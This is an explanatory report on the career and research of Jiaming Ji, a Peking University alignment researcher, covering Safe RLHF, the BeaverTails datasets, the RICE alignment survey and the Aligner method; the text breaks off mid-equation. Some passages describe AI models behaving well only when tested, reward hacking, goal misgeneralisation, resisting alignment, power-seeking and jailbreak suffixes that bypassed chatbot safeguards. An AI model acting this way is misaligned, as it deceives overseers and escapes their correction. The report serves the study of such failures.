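# Jiaming Ji: career and research on AI alignment at Peking University

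## Who is Jiaming Ji, and what has the career been so far?

Jiaming Ji (吉嘉铭) is a doctoral researcher at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Ji works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and mostly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Ji is known mainly for two publications. Ji led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, a long guide to the field that first appeared in autumn 2023. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that a model tends to slip back towards its earlier behaviour when it is trained further. That paper appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in final form a year later, and it won a best paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs one of the main conferences on language technology.

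### Pre-training, fine-tuning and human feedback

A language model learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. A model that does this well can continue a textbook, a love letter or a recipe for poison, since the text contained all of them. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Much of what makes a chatbot polite, useful or cautious comes from this second stage.

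Writing good answers by hand is slow, and nobody has a formula for a good one. People can, however, say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. Developers first gather a preference dataset, a collection of answers that people have compared or labelled. With it they train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. In the usual set-up, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers imply a probability that a person would prefer A:

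P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour. Because the reward model replaces human judges throughout this step, its errors can pass into the chatbot.

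### From Zhejiang to Beijing and Hong Kong

Before the doctorate, Ji did research with Gang Pan at Zhejiang University on neuromorphic computing (machines modelled on networks of nerve cells) and brain-computer interfaces, according to a copy of Ji's home page stored on 1 March 2026. The biography lists no dates or degree for this period, so Ji's undergraduate education, at Zhejiang or elsewhere, is unconfirmed.

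The papers by Ji and Pan listed in dblp's *Jiaming Ji*, an entry in a large computer science bibliography, all concern safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. The earliest is a preprint from February 2022. By September of that year, Yaodong Yang of Peking University had co-written a paper on the same subject with Ji and Pan, so the two supervisors' groups overlapped for a time. Juntao Dai, who also publishes as Josef Dai, co-wrote all of these papers and has remained one of Ji's closest collaborators.

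In November 2022 Ji was part of the Peking University team that won a prize at the MyoChallenge, a competition at NeurIPS, the large annual conference on machine learning. Entrants had to train a controller for a simulated human hand with muscles and tendons. The organisers, Caggiano, Wang and colleagues (2023), set two tasks: turning a die in the hand to a required position, and rolling two Baoding balls around each other in the palm. Ji writes on the home page of having "won the championship", but the team was joint winner of the die task, as Geng and An (2022) reported in *Co-winner Die Rotation*. Siripurapu (2022) gave a talk of the same title for the other joint winner, an Austrian team. A third team won the Baoding task, as Patel (2022) recorded in *Winner Boading Ball*.

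Ji's contribution to the entry is hard to measure. The winners' slides, by Geng, An and colleagues (2022), in *MyoChallenge*, list seven people, with Ji fourth after three marked as equal contributors. Their method combined reward shaping (partial credit that steers the learner towards the goal), a curriculum from easy to hard cases, and training on several targets at once. The work was in robotics and had little to do with safety.

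Ji seems to have begun the doctorate in 2023. Ji's older home page, whose latest entry is from February 2024, lists Ji as a "first-year PhD student". By then Ji already had a sizeable body of work with Yang's group. Ji's news list begins with the October 2022 release of OmniSafe, a software framework for safe reinforcement learning. It then includes three papers at NeurIPS 2023 and ends with the launch of the correction method Aligner in February 2024.

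Yaodong Yang supervises Ji's doctorate. Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* gives the supervisor's field as game intelligence and decision-making, which includes reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems. Yang is also chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Yaodong Yang*, a profile by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that made Yang a fellow in 2024. Yang leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab), whose website lists its subjects as decision making, strategic interaction and value alignment for artificial general intelligence. Most of the datasets and methods associated with Ji came from the lab's AI safety group, the PKU-Alignment Group.

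This makes it difficult to credit individuals. In an account of its AI safety research, Peking University attributes the BeaverTails dataset, the Safe RLHF algorithm and the survey's four aims of alignment to "the team led by Researcher Yang Yaodong". Ji is the first-listed author of BeaverTails and the survey, and the fourth of eight on Safe RLHF. The university's wording and the author lists are compatible, since a supervisor can lead a programme while students run its separate projects, but neither shows who had which idea.

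While working on the doctorate, Ji is also a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with the computer scientist Yike Guo. The home page gives no starting date. Guo had already co-written the 2023 survey with Ji, and their collaboration became frequent in March 2025. Eleven of the fourteen preprints that dblp lists under Ji's name for March to June of that year also list Guo and Sirui Han, another regular co-author.

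Several of these joint papers apply alignment research to law, finance and national politics. Their abstracts are collected in *Jiaming Ji*, the ACL Anthology's list of Ji's papers. *SafeLawBench* (2025) tests language models on what the law treats as a risk, using 24,860 multiple-choice questions. The twenty models tested averaged 68.8 per cent, and none scored above 80.5 per cent. *LegalReasoner*, from the same year, checks a model's reasoning about a court case step by step and corrects the errors. On a dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong cases, it raised one model's agreement with the courts from about 72 to about 80 per cent. Another paper compares language models' answers with the values of five countries, including China and the United States. Ji is the third or fourth author of all three papers, so they are better evidence of whom Ji works with than of Ji's own research programme.

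As of 1 March 2026, Ji was still a doctoral student at Peking University and a visiting scholar in Hong Kong. Papers with Ji's name kept appearing through 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether Ji has finished the doctorate.

### Grants and awards

Ji's most substantial award in 2024 was a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research. The foundation set up the grant scheme on trial in 2023 to let doctoral students do independent research. Xiamen University's *Two PhD Students from Our School Receive Funding from the First Batch* (2024) puts the grant's value at 300,000 yuan per project, or roughly 40,000 US dollars, over two or three years. Ji was in this first batch and claims to have been Peking University's only recipient "in the field of intelligence". No other source confirms this, and Ji does not define that field. Peking University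 could well have had many recipients overall, since one school at Xiamen University had two.

Ji's home page is the only source for two further awards in 2024. A copy stored on 7 February 2026 lists the Peking University President Scholarship in May, which Ji calls the highest honour for doctoral research, and the CIE-Tencent Doctoral Research Incentive Project in December. The second is a scheme of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a learned society, and the technology company Tencent. Ji does not say which work either award was for.

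Apple (2025) named Ji one of that year's 21 Apple Scholars in AIML (AI and machine learning), a fellowship that gives doctoral students funding, a mentor at the company and the chance of an internship. Universities nominate candidates, and Apple chooses among them for innovative research and leadership. Ji was the only one of the 21 in the subject category "AI for Ethics and Fairness". Ji names two mentors, Rin Metcalf Susa and Natalie Mackraz, and mentions no internship.

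### Work on deployed models

Ji emphasizes the practical use of research and cites the models Baichuan 2, HKGAI-v1, Pengcheng Brain and MedGuide as examples. The evidence of Ji's involvement is stronger for some of these models than for others.

The evidence is best for Baichuan 2, a family of language models that the Chinese company Baichuan released for anyone to download in September 2023. Ji's news list for that month describes Ji as "a core member" of the work on RLHF. The technical report partly supports this, since Ji is one of its 55 authors. Five people who wrote the BeaverTails paper with Ji that year are also listed, which suggests that a good part of the Peking University team took part. The report lists its authors alphabetically by first name, so Ji's place in the list doesn't show how much Ji contributed.

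The evidence that Ji worked on HKGAI-v1, a Hong Kong model, and Pengcheng Brain is indirect. The Berggruen Institute credits Yang with a leading role in the alignment and open release of a Hong Kong model called HKGAI and of Pengcheng Naohai 33B, which is presumably the model Ji calls Pengcheng Brain. A student of Yang's could easily have worked on both, but the institute does not mention Ji, and the description of Ji's role comes from Ji.

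MedGuide is a model for medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Ji writes that hospitals have deployed it to support doctors and nurses in emergency departments, and that this is a source of pride beyond the academic results. Peking University's *Improving Lives with AI, One Question at a Time* (2026), a profile of the undergraduate Boyuan Chen, describes a healthcare model that Chen and teammates built. According to the profile, the model covers more than 6,000 diseases, several hospitals use it, and it has served more than 100,000 requests. This may be the same system, since Chen is one of Ji's regular co-authors, but the profile mentions neither MedGuide nor Ji. Request counts show only that hospitals use a model, and assessing it for triage requires knowing how often it misjudges urgent cases.

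### The publication record

At the end of January 2026, dblp listed 72 entries under the name Jiaming Ji. This overstates Ji's output because many works appear twice, as a preprint and in published form. At least two papers, on object detection and on data-centre traffic, also seem to be by other people with the same name, since none of Ji's usual collaborators worked on them.

The ACL Anthology is a smaller and cleaner sample, with eighteen of Ji's papers up to late 2026. Yang is a co-author of twelve, Juntao Dai of eleven, and Guo and Han of ten each. Ji is first author of three: the prize-winning paper, a dataset paper and a short Chinese version of the survey. Ji is a middle author of fourteen others.

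Ji also often shares first authorship. Boyuan Chen's *Undergraduate Research Overview* lists Chen, Donghai Hong and Ji as equal contributors to *InterMT*, a 2025 paper on conversations that mix text and images, in which Ji's name comes third. Ji shared first authorship of OmniSafe with two colleagues. A plain list of names doesn't show when authorship is shared, so it makes Ji's part look larger on some papers and smaller on others.

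More recently Ji has begun to appear last in author lists, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the person who supervised the work. In December 2025 Sitong Fang and colleagues released *Debate with Images*, a study of how to detect deceptive behaviour in models that handle pictures as well as text, with Yang second to last and Ji last. The change is clearer still in a project on whether slower, step-by-step reasoning makes such models more truthful. The team wrote 5,000 prompts of increasing difficulty, which 50 people annotated, and found that the slower models were more prone to invent plausible details when images were incomplete or misleading. Ji was first author and Fang second on a May 2025 preprint on this theme, *The Mirage of Multimodality*. When the study appeared in the proceedings of ACL 2026, it had the same ten authors, but Fang was first and Ji was last, after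 Yang.

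## How did Ji move from safe reinforcement learning to language models?

Ji began working on language models in 2023, after applying safe reinforcement learning to simulated robots. Safe RLHF, a method Ji helped develop, puts the same kind of limit on the harm in a chatbot's answers, with nearly the same equations. Harm is harder to measure in text than in a simulator, which can register every time a robot drives into a forbidden area. Nobody can write a simple rule that counts the harm in a paragraph of advice, so the Peking University group had people judge about 100,000 answers and trained a model to imitate their judgements.

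### Reward under a limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy π is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Let J_R(π) be the total reward that a policy earns on average, and J_C(π) the total cost, where cost is whatever the designer counts as harm. Safe reinforcement learning then poses a constrained problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the limit. A designer could instead maximise reward minus a weighted cost, but would then have to guess the weight in advance. With a constraint, the designer only sets how much harm is tolerable, and training determines the weight.

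The Lagrangian method is a standard way of finding that rate. It combines the two quantities into a single score:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as a price on each unit of cost above the limit. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The step size α controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. In an invented example, the cost limit d is 25, α is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. The measured cost is 35, ten units over the limit, so λ rises by 1.0 to 1.5. At the old λ, a risky shortcut that gained one unit of reward for one unit of cost was worth taking, since it scored 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the new λ, it scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and training steers the policy away from it. If the cost later falls to 20, λ drops by 0.5 to 1.0 and the shortcut scores zero. Because λ responds to costs that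 have already been incurred, the cost tends to swing around the limit before it settles.

### Simulated robots

Ji was second author of *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), a NeurIPS paper that introduced the CUP algorithm. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm, describes each round of CUP as two steps. CUP first looks for a policy that earns more reward without moving far from the current one. It then projects the result back by finding a nearby policy that respects the cost limit. Both steps need only the slope of the objective, not its curvature, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. The 2022 paper derived bounds on how much reward and cost can change in an update. It also compared CUP with many existing methods and reported good results on both reward and safety.

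A later benchmark from Ji's own group, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gave more mixed results. It includes a collection of simulated tasks and a library of 16 algorithms, which the group ran across 54 environments. The robots range from a simple moving point to a four-legged walker. They must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and they incur costs for entering hazardous areas or knocking over vases. Other tasks reward a robot for running fast but set a speed limit. The collection extends Safety Gym, an earlier OpenAI suite that relied on software unsupported since 2021.

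CUP kept its average cost within the limit on all six speed tasks for single robots, but on only 11 of the 20 navigation tasks in the main results. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on five of the speed tasks and 14 of the navigation tasks. It adds a penalty on cost, weighted by λ, to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that developers also use for RLHF. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent lower cost than plain PPO but earned 45 per cent less reward. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because the tasks reward speed, which the limit restricts.

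The benchmark also confirmed the swings, with PPO-Lagrangian spending more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO, which builds the constraint into each update. A variant of PPO-Lagrangian that also accounts for past errors and the direction of change was steadier. All of this work was in simulation, and Ji and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully covered constraints arising from human concerns.

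In 2023, Ji and colleagues released *OmniSafe*, a software framework for safe reinforcement learning research. It offers interchangeable components, documentation and support for training across many machines, so researchers can try a new algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

### Collecting judgements of harm

Writing text fits the same framework. The situation is the prompt and the words so far, the action is the next word, and the policy is the language model. The reward is a score for helpfulness, and the cost is a score for harmfulness. Both scores have to come from people and are given once the answer is complete.

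*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of human judgements about answers to questions. It contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons between answers for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness. In most earlier preference datasets, annotators made one overall choice between answers, so they had to decide for themselves how much danger a useful answer could carry. Three people share first authorship of the paper in random order, so Ji's being listed first carries no extra credit.

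About 70 annotators worked in two stages. They first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it passed all 14, and a dangerous question with a good refusal could pass. The annotators then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness.

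Before the team adopted this procedure, annotators did everything in one pass, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Dividing the work raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 per cent. Over two months, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent.

The annotators agreed with one another less often. They agreed on 81.68 per cent of safety labels, but on only 62.39 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50 per cent. They could usually agree on whether an answer was harmful, but often disagreed about which of two answers was worse. A large dataset averages out some of this noise, but it can't remove a bias that the annotators share.

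The annotators probably shared some biases, since they all worked for one data company and each had to match at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers on an entrance test. Ji and colleagues conceded that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the preferences in the data. The annotation guide also reflects political choices. It requires neutrality on contested subjects, including the Chinese government and the American president, and treats strong opinions as unsafe. It lists "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" alongside arson and rape in a category for violence and incitement. Developers who train models on the labels adopt these choices too, perhaps without having read the guide.

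### From labels to Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used labels of this kind to train a chatbot under a constraint. Dai, Ji and two others contributed equally. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers a higher score, C.

Comparing two answers shows only which is worse, but setting a limit requires a fixed point on the scale. The team therefore trained the cost model to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, with zero representing an imaginary borderline answer. A score of 2 implies a probability of about 88 per cent that an answer is more harmful than the borderline one, and a score of −2 implies about 12 per cent.

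The constrained problem is still to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and a stricter −3 in the next two. As before, the multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but λ now changes by a factor instead of a fixed amount. The algorithm is a version of PPO-Lagrangian, which the group had tested on robots.

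Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and trained it in three rounds, collecting fresh answers and labels each time. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers from the current model. On the test prompts, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Gains of that size normally mean that the final model would beat the original about 89 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

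To test whether a simpler method would do as well, the team also tried subtracting cost from reward at seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge the comparison, and the results support adjusting the weight during training, at least for one small model.

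The fall to 2.45 per cent should also be treated with caution. The team wrote or selected the test prompts, and took some of them from its own attacks on the models. The tests covered single exchanges, not long conversations in which a user keeps pressing for a harmful answer. A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds gave the wrong safety label to about 14 per cent of answers. An earlier model from the BeaverTails experiments still helped with some harmful requests when its developers increased the randomness of its word choice.

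### What the limit guarantees

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stronger goal, that no answer should have a positive cost. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer. A limit on the average still allows some harmful answers. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −4 and one harmful answer has a cost of 5, the average is −3.1, which satisfies the stricter limit of −3.

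*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on Safe RLHF, criticises it for giving no formal assurance that the trained model is likely to meet its constraint, even on average. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism, that researchers had validated existing approaches only by experiment. It offers two algorithms that provably converge on a solution, need no separate reward model and allow for conversations of any length. The proofs cover only the optimisation, so an algorithm that converges will still learn the wrong limit if people label the wrong things as harmful.

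*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to respect the limits, including versions that exist only to gather feedback. Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee this, because it raises the penalty only after the model has broken the limit. This is a minor problem when only paid annotators see the early answers, but it would be a serious one for a system that learns from the public.

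The same 2026 paper describes Safe RLHF in a form that can have several limits, for example on toxicity, deception and privacy violations. The original experiments had only one limit, applied to an average, so insults, leaked addresses and recipes for poison all counted toward it, and a reduction in one could allow more of another. The general theory allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit and Lagrange multiplier, but each would need its own labels.

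In one BeaverTails test, Ji and colleagues replaced their cost model, which was trained on rankings, with 14 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each category of harm. They used either the average or the highest of the classifiers' outputs as the cost. In comparisons evaluated using GPT-4, the language model trained with the original cost model was more harmless than Alpaca-7B 82.57 per cent of the time, against 64.50 per cent with the highest output and 59.07 per cent with the average. The result shows that rankings make a better single score than the classifiers do. Because both alternatives also reduced the 14 outputs to one number, the test leaves open whether several separate limits would work better still.

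### Degrees of harm

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used three levels of severity in *PKU-SafeRLHF* to try to improve on yes-or-no labels, which put a rude remark and a plan for mass murder in the same class. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm calls for professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. The dataset has 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs in 19 categories of harm and 166,800 preference items. Ji and Donghai Hong led the project as equal contributors, and the final version appeared at ACL 2025.

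The severity labels were most useful for filtering. A classifier trained on them was 93 per cent accurate at separating safe from unsafe answers and 85 per cent accurate at identifying the severity level. In the constrained training, the cost model still learned from a label of harmful or harmless, so severity could affect it only through the comparisons. Its scores did follow people's safety grades, which is some evidence that one number can capture both whether an answer is harmful and how harmful it is.

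The new data also allowed a cleaner test of separate labels. The team collected both overall and separate preferences for the same answers, then trained models on each. For the chatbot built on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, separate labels raised the harmlessness win rate over the untrained version from 88.6 to 94.0 per cent. For the oldest of the three chatbots, the rate rose only from 86.1 to 86.5 per cent. Helpfulness improved for all three. Separate labels seem to help, but less than the early results suggested.

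This time 28 annotators worked with GPT-4, which suggested a label and explained it before they decided. Their labels matched GPT-4's 82.3 per cent of the time. That figure may make the data look more reliable than it is, since people who see a suggestion first tend to go along with it. The labels now also partly reflect the judgement of an American company's model.

The grading guide still clearly reflects local norms. It rates three things alike as moderate harm: serious injury to an individual, organised but unauthorised protests of medium size, and saying that a government should fall, even when nobody acts on it. This scale is not a neutral measure of danger, though a government might defend it as a reflection of its laws. A model trained on it could learn to treat ordinary political dissent as a hazard. Ji and colleagues did not test for that effect.

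### Adding images

In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), Ji, Chen and colleagues extended the method to models that take both images and text. A harmless question can become dangerous when paired with a particular image, so they built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, in which the image contributes to the harm. On one of the models they tested, harmful prompts succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time as text alone and 27.6 per cent of the time with the image.

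Harm again proved harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences with 82.2 per cent accuracy and the cost model with 54.5 per cent, barely better than chance. The cost model reached about 80 per cent with 30,000 comparisons. Training was also unstable because λ could grow so large that the model broke down, so the team capped it. In the run they describe, λ rose rapidly to the cap, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then fluctuated for a time before falling to zero.

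The main reported result is a 34.2 per cent improvement in safety and a 34.3 per cent improvement in helpfulness. These figures seem to be measured relative to a 50 per cent win rate. LLaVA-1.6, one of the three models, won an average of about 67 per cent of comparisons with the version without this training on both measures, which is about a third higher than 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the comparisons.

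Training for safety alone could produce much safer models. On the team's own test, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained this way had a safety win rate of 95.7 per cent, against 57.9 per cent for Safe RLHF-V. The comparison shows how much safety a developer may give up to balance the method's two goals. It isn't evidence against seeking that balance, since a model can score high on safety by refusing a great deal.

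### Old answers, newer models

The principle of separate labels applies to any model, but the answers in the datasets have become dated. Those in the first version of BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot built on Meta's original Llama. PKU-SafeRLHF added answers from chatbots built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, none with more than eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ji and colleagues chose small models partly so that university researchers could afford to repeat the training. A cost model trained only on these chatbots' crude mistakes may miss the subtler ones of a stronger model, and single answers provide little evidence of harm that builds up over a long task.

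Other researchers soon reused the group's data and models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 BeaverTails examples to test a different training method. In some experiments, it also treated labels from the group's released reward and cost models as correct, so any errors in those models affected the test. In 2026, *Suan*, a paper on safety alignment, cited BeaverTails, and *PoEM*, a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, cited PKU-SafeRLHF. These citations show that researchers still know about the datasets, but not whether they still train on them.

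Safe RLHF is also expensive. It needs two kinds of human judgement, and its reward and cost models were each as large as the chatbot. Dai and colleagues called the financial costs substantial. In 2024, Ji's team proposed Aligner as a cheaper alternative to RLHF.

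## What do Ji's alignment survey and the Aligner method propose?

In October 2023, the same month the Peking University group released its alignment method Safe RLHF, Ji and 24 co-authors published a survey of the field. *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the field into work on training systems well and work on checking and governing them. Aligner, which followed four months later, belongs to the first category. It trains a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers.

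Many of the survey's authors are Ji's regular collaborators in Beijing. Others include Yike Guo in Hong Kong, Stephen McAleer, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They announced the survey on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to point out missing references. One reader called the survey "a grab bag of things" but liked its explanations of how people might supervise very capable systems.

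*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a 21-page Chinese version of the survey for beginners, followed in July 2024. Ji, Qiu and colleagues presented it at the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics. This version has only four authors. It keeps the survey's structure but uses Safe RLHF as an example and moves the discussion of human values into the section on governance.

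*ACM Computing Surveys* published a 38-page version in 2026, retitled *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. According to Jiaming Ji's dblp page, five authors joined and one left, bringing the total to 29. Ji, Tianyi Qiu and Boyuan Chen are listed first in all three versions, but the survey's views belong to the whole group.

### Four aims

The survey sums up the goals of alignment as robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A robust system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. Many chatbots fall short of this. They refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal.

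Interpretability means people can understand a system's real reasoning. Behavioural tests alone can't show what that reasoning is, because a dishonest system could behave well only during tests. If a model rejects a loan application, researchers might inspect the network to see whether the decision rested on the applicant's income or postcode.

A controllable system accepts human correction, such as being shut down halfway through a task or given a new goal. Ethicality means following moral and social norms. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications violates those norms, even if the employer wanted them marked down.

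RICE adds robustness and controllability to an older standard, under which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. RICE doesn't rank its four aims, so it gives no guidance when two of them conflict, as when an owner orders a controllable system to do something unethical. The survey treats a system that serves a malicious user as aligned with that user but not with "universally held human values". Elsewhere it acknowledges that such values may not exist, though some values recur across cultures. The norms used for alignment depend heavily on who writes them, as the group's own labelling guides showed.

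### The alignment cycle

The cycle starts with alignment requirements, which specify what a system must do, in which settings, and how to measure it. Forward alignment trains the system to meet them. It includes learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, which means preserving good behaviour when inputs differ from those in training. Backward alignment covers assurance, which gathers evidence about how the system behaves, and governance, which makes and enforces rules. People use what they learn in the backward phase to revise the requirements, and training begins again.

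Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant must give the doses on the label, send anyone with dangerous symptoms to a pharmacist, and stop when a pharmacist takes over. Pharmacists compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the assistant towards the ones they prefer. But the practice questions all come from calm adults asking about themselves, and good advice also pleases these customers, so the developers can't tell from the feedback whether the assistant has learned to advise well or only to please. They therefore add harder cases, such as a frightened parent or a customer who lies about a prescription.

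Before release, a separate team tries to make the assistant fail (red teaming). A regulator sets conditions for its use, and an outside auditor reads a sample of the conversations. Six months later, the auditor finds that the assistant reassures any customer who insists they are fine, which the requirements did not forbid. The company adds a rule that the assistant must first ask about symptoms and other medicines, and the pharmacists go back to comparing answers with the new rule in mind.

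In this example, pharmacists can tell good advice from bad. Scalable oversight is the harder problem of judging work that people can't check themselves. In one proposal, recursive reward modelling, people evaluate each new model with help from the less capable models they have already trained. It assumes that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

Another proposal is debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Ji and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a judge who can't tell from one position which player is ahead may find out by watching the rest of the game. Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and some questions may be too complicated for any judge to understand.

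### Causes of misalignment and extreme risk

The survey traces misalignment to mechanisms such as reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behaviour later, as in the example of the pharmacy assistant that learned to please.

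Even honest human feedback can mislead a reward model. In an example the survey takes from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. A person who compares single outcomes will prefer A 60 per cent of the time, although B is worth 4 on average. A reward model trained on such comparisons can therefore favour A, the worse option.

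Some features that make a system more useful, such as knowledge of its own situation, long-range goals and internet access, could also make these faults more dangerous. *AI Alignment* cites three kinds of early evidence. Lehman and colleagues described simulated organisms that evolved to reproduce more slowly while being tested. Perez and colleagues found that language models often suggested seeking power, and that RLHF strengthened this tendency. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power.

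The first two results come from simple simulations and from models' responses to prompts, and the proof applies to ideal strategies that real systems may not learn. The survey calls some of the dangerous features speculative but argues for studying them anyway, because the change from controlled to uncontrolled AI "may be just one step away".

Two further dangers don't require misalignment. Terrorists could use an obedient model to help design a pathogen, and a cautious developer could cut safety testing for fear that a rival would overtake it. Better training methods would solve neither problem, which is one reason the survey includes governance.

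### Governance and open models

The Chinese version divides AI governance among governments, companies and third parties. Governments make and enforce the law, and companies are regulated but also police themselves. Universities and non-profit organisations audit systems and advise governments. Ji and colleagues also want international agreements to prevent an arms race and to spread the benefits of AI, which might otherwise stay with a few countries and companies.

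Ji and his co-authors give more space to the dispute over open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Supporters argue that more people will find and fix faults, and that power over the technology will be less concentrated. Critics reply that anyone can fine-tune an open model for harm. Open models can also help attackers break closed ones. Zou and colleagues used two versions of the open model Vicuna to develop strings of text that, when added to a prompt, also bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

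According to Ji and colleagues, the mainstream view in 2024 was that openly releasing models posed no major risk yet, provided that developers prepared for one. For example, developers could measure how easily others might fine-tune a model for misuse, and release it in stages. The open models Ji and colleagues name are Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, so the judgement is a poor guide to the much stronger models of 2026.

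### Rival ways of dividing the field

An older scheme divides the problem into outer alignment (giving a system the right goal) and inner alignment (making sure the system adopts it). The survey argues that researchers use these terms in different ways and that the scheme can create unnecessary problems. In the survey's own scheme, learning from feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. Assurance and governance have no counterpart in the older scheme. This makes the survey's scheme more useful for sorting practical work, though it explains less about why a system fails.

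Other researchers have adopted the forward and backward division, but not always in the same form. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the division to limit its scope to forward methods, but excludes distribution shift, which the survey counts as half of forward alignment. The paper examines whether different safety techniques tend to fail together. This can't be determined from the survey's categories, because a training method and a test could both fail for the same reason, such as a model behaving well only when observed.

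*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the line between forward and backward alignment is often less strict than the survey implies. It adds a second division, between empirical alignment, which fits a system to people's observed preferences, and prescriptive alignment, which gives it explicit rules. This division concerns where the requirements should come from, which the survey's cycle leaves open.

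The best reply to the first objection is that Ji and colleagues describe the two phases as not separate, and write that backward alignment can take place during forward alignment. However, this means the categories overlap. For example, red teaming counts as assurance when it measures a system's faults, but as forward alignment when developers train on the results.

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the survey's terms to propose a different kind of backward alignment. It would keep the safety objective separate from the model so that institutions could inspect, certify and reuse the objective. Aligner also keeps its safety training outside the main model, but in a second language model that is no easier to inspect.

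### How Aligner works

RLHF has to be repeated for each new model, and it requires access to the model's parameters, which companies often keep secret. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate corrector. The original model answers the user's question, and the corrector then uses both the question and the answer to write an improved version. Ji and Boyuan Chen contributed equally to the paper, which appeared as a preprint and then at NeurIPS.

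The corrector learns from triples of a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Let μ(y_c | y_o, x) be the probability that the corrector produces the corrected answer when given the other two. Training adjusts the corrector to

minimise −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

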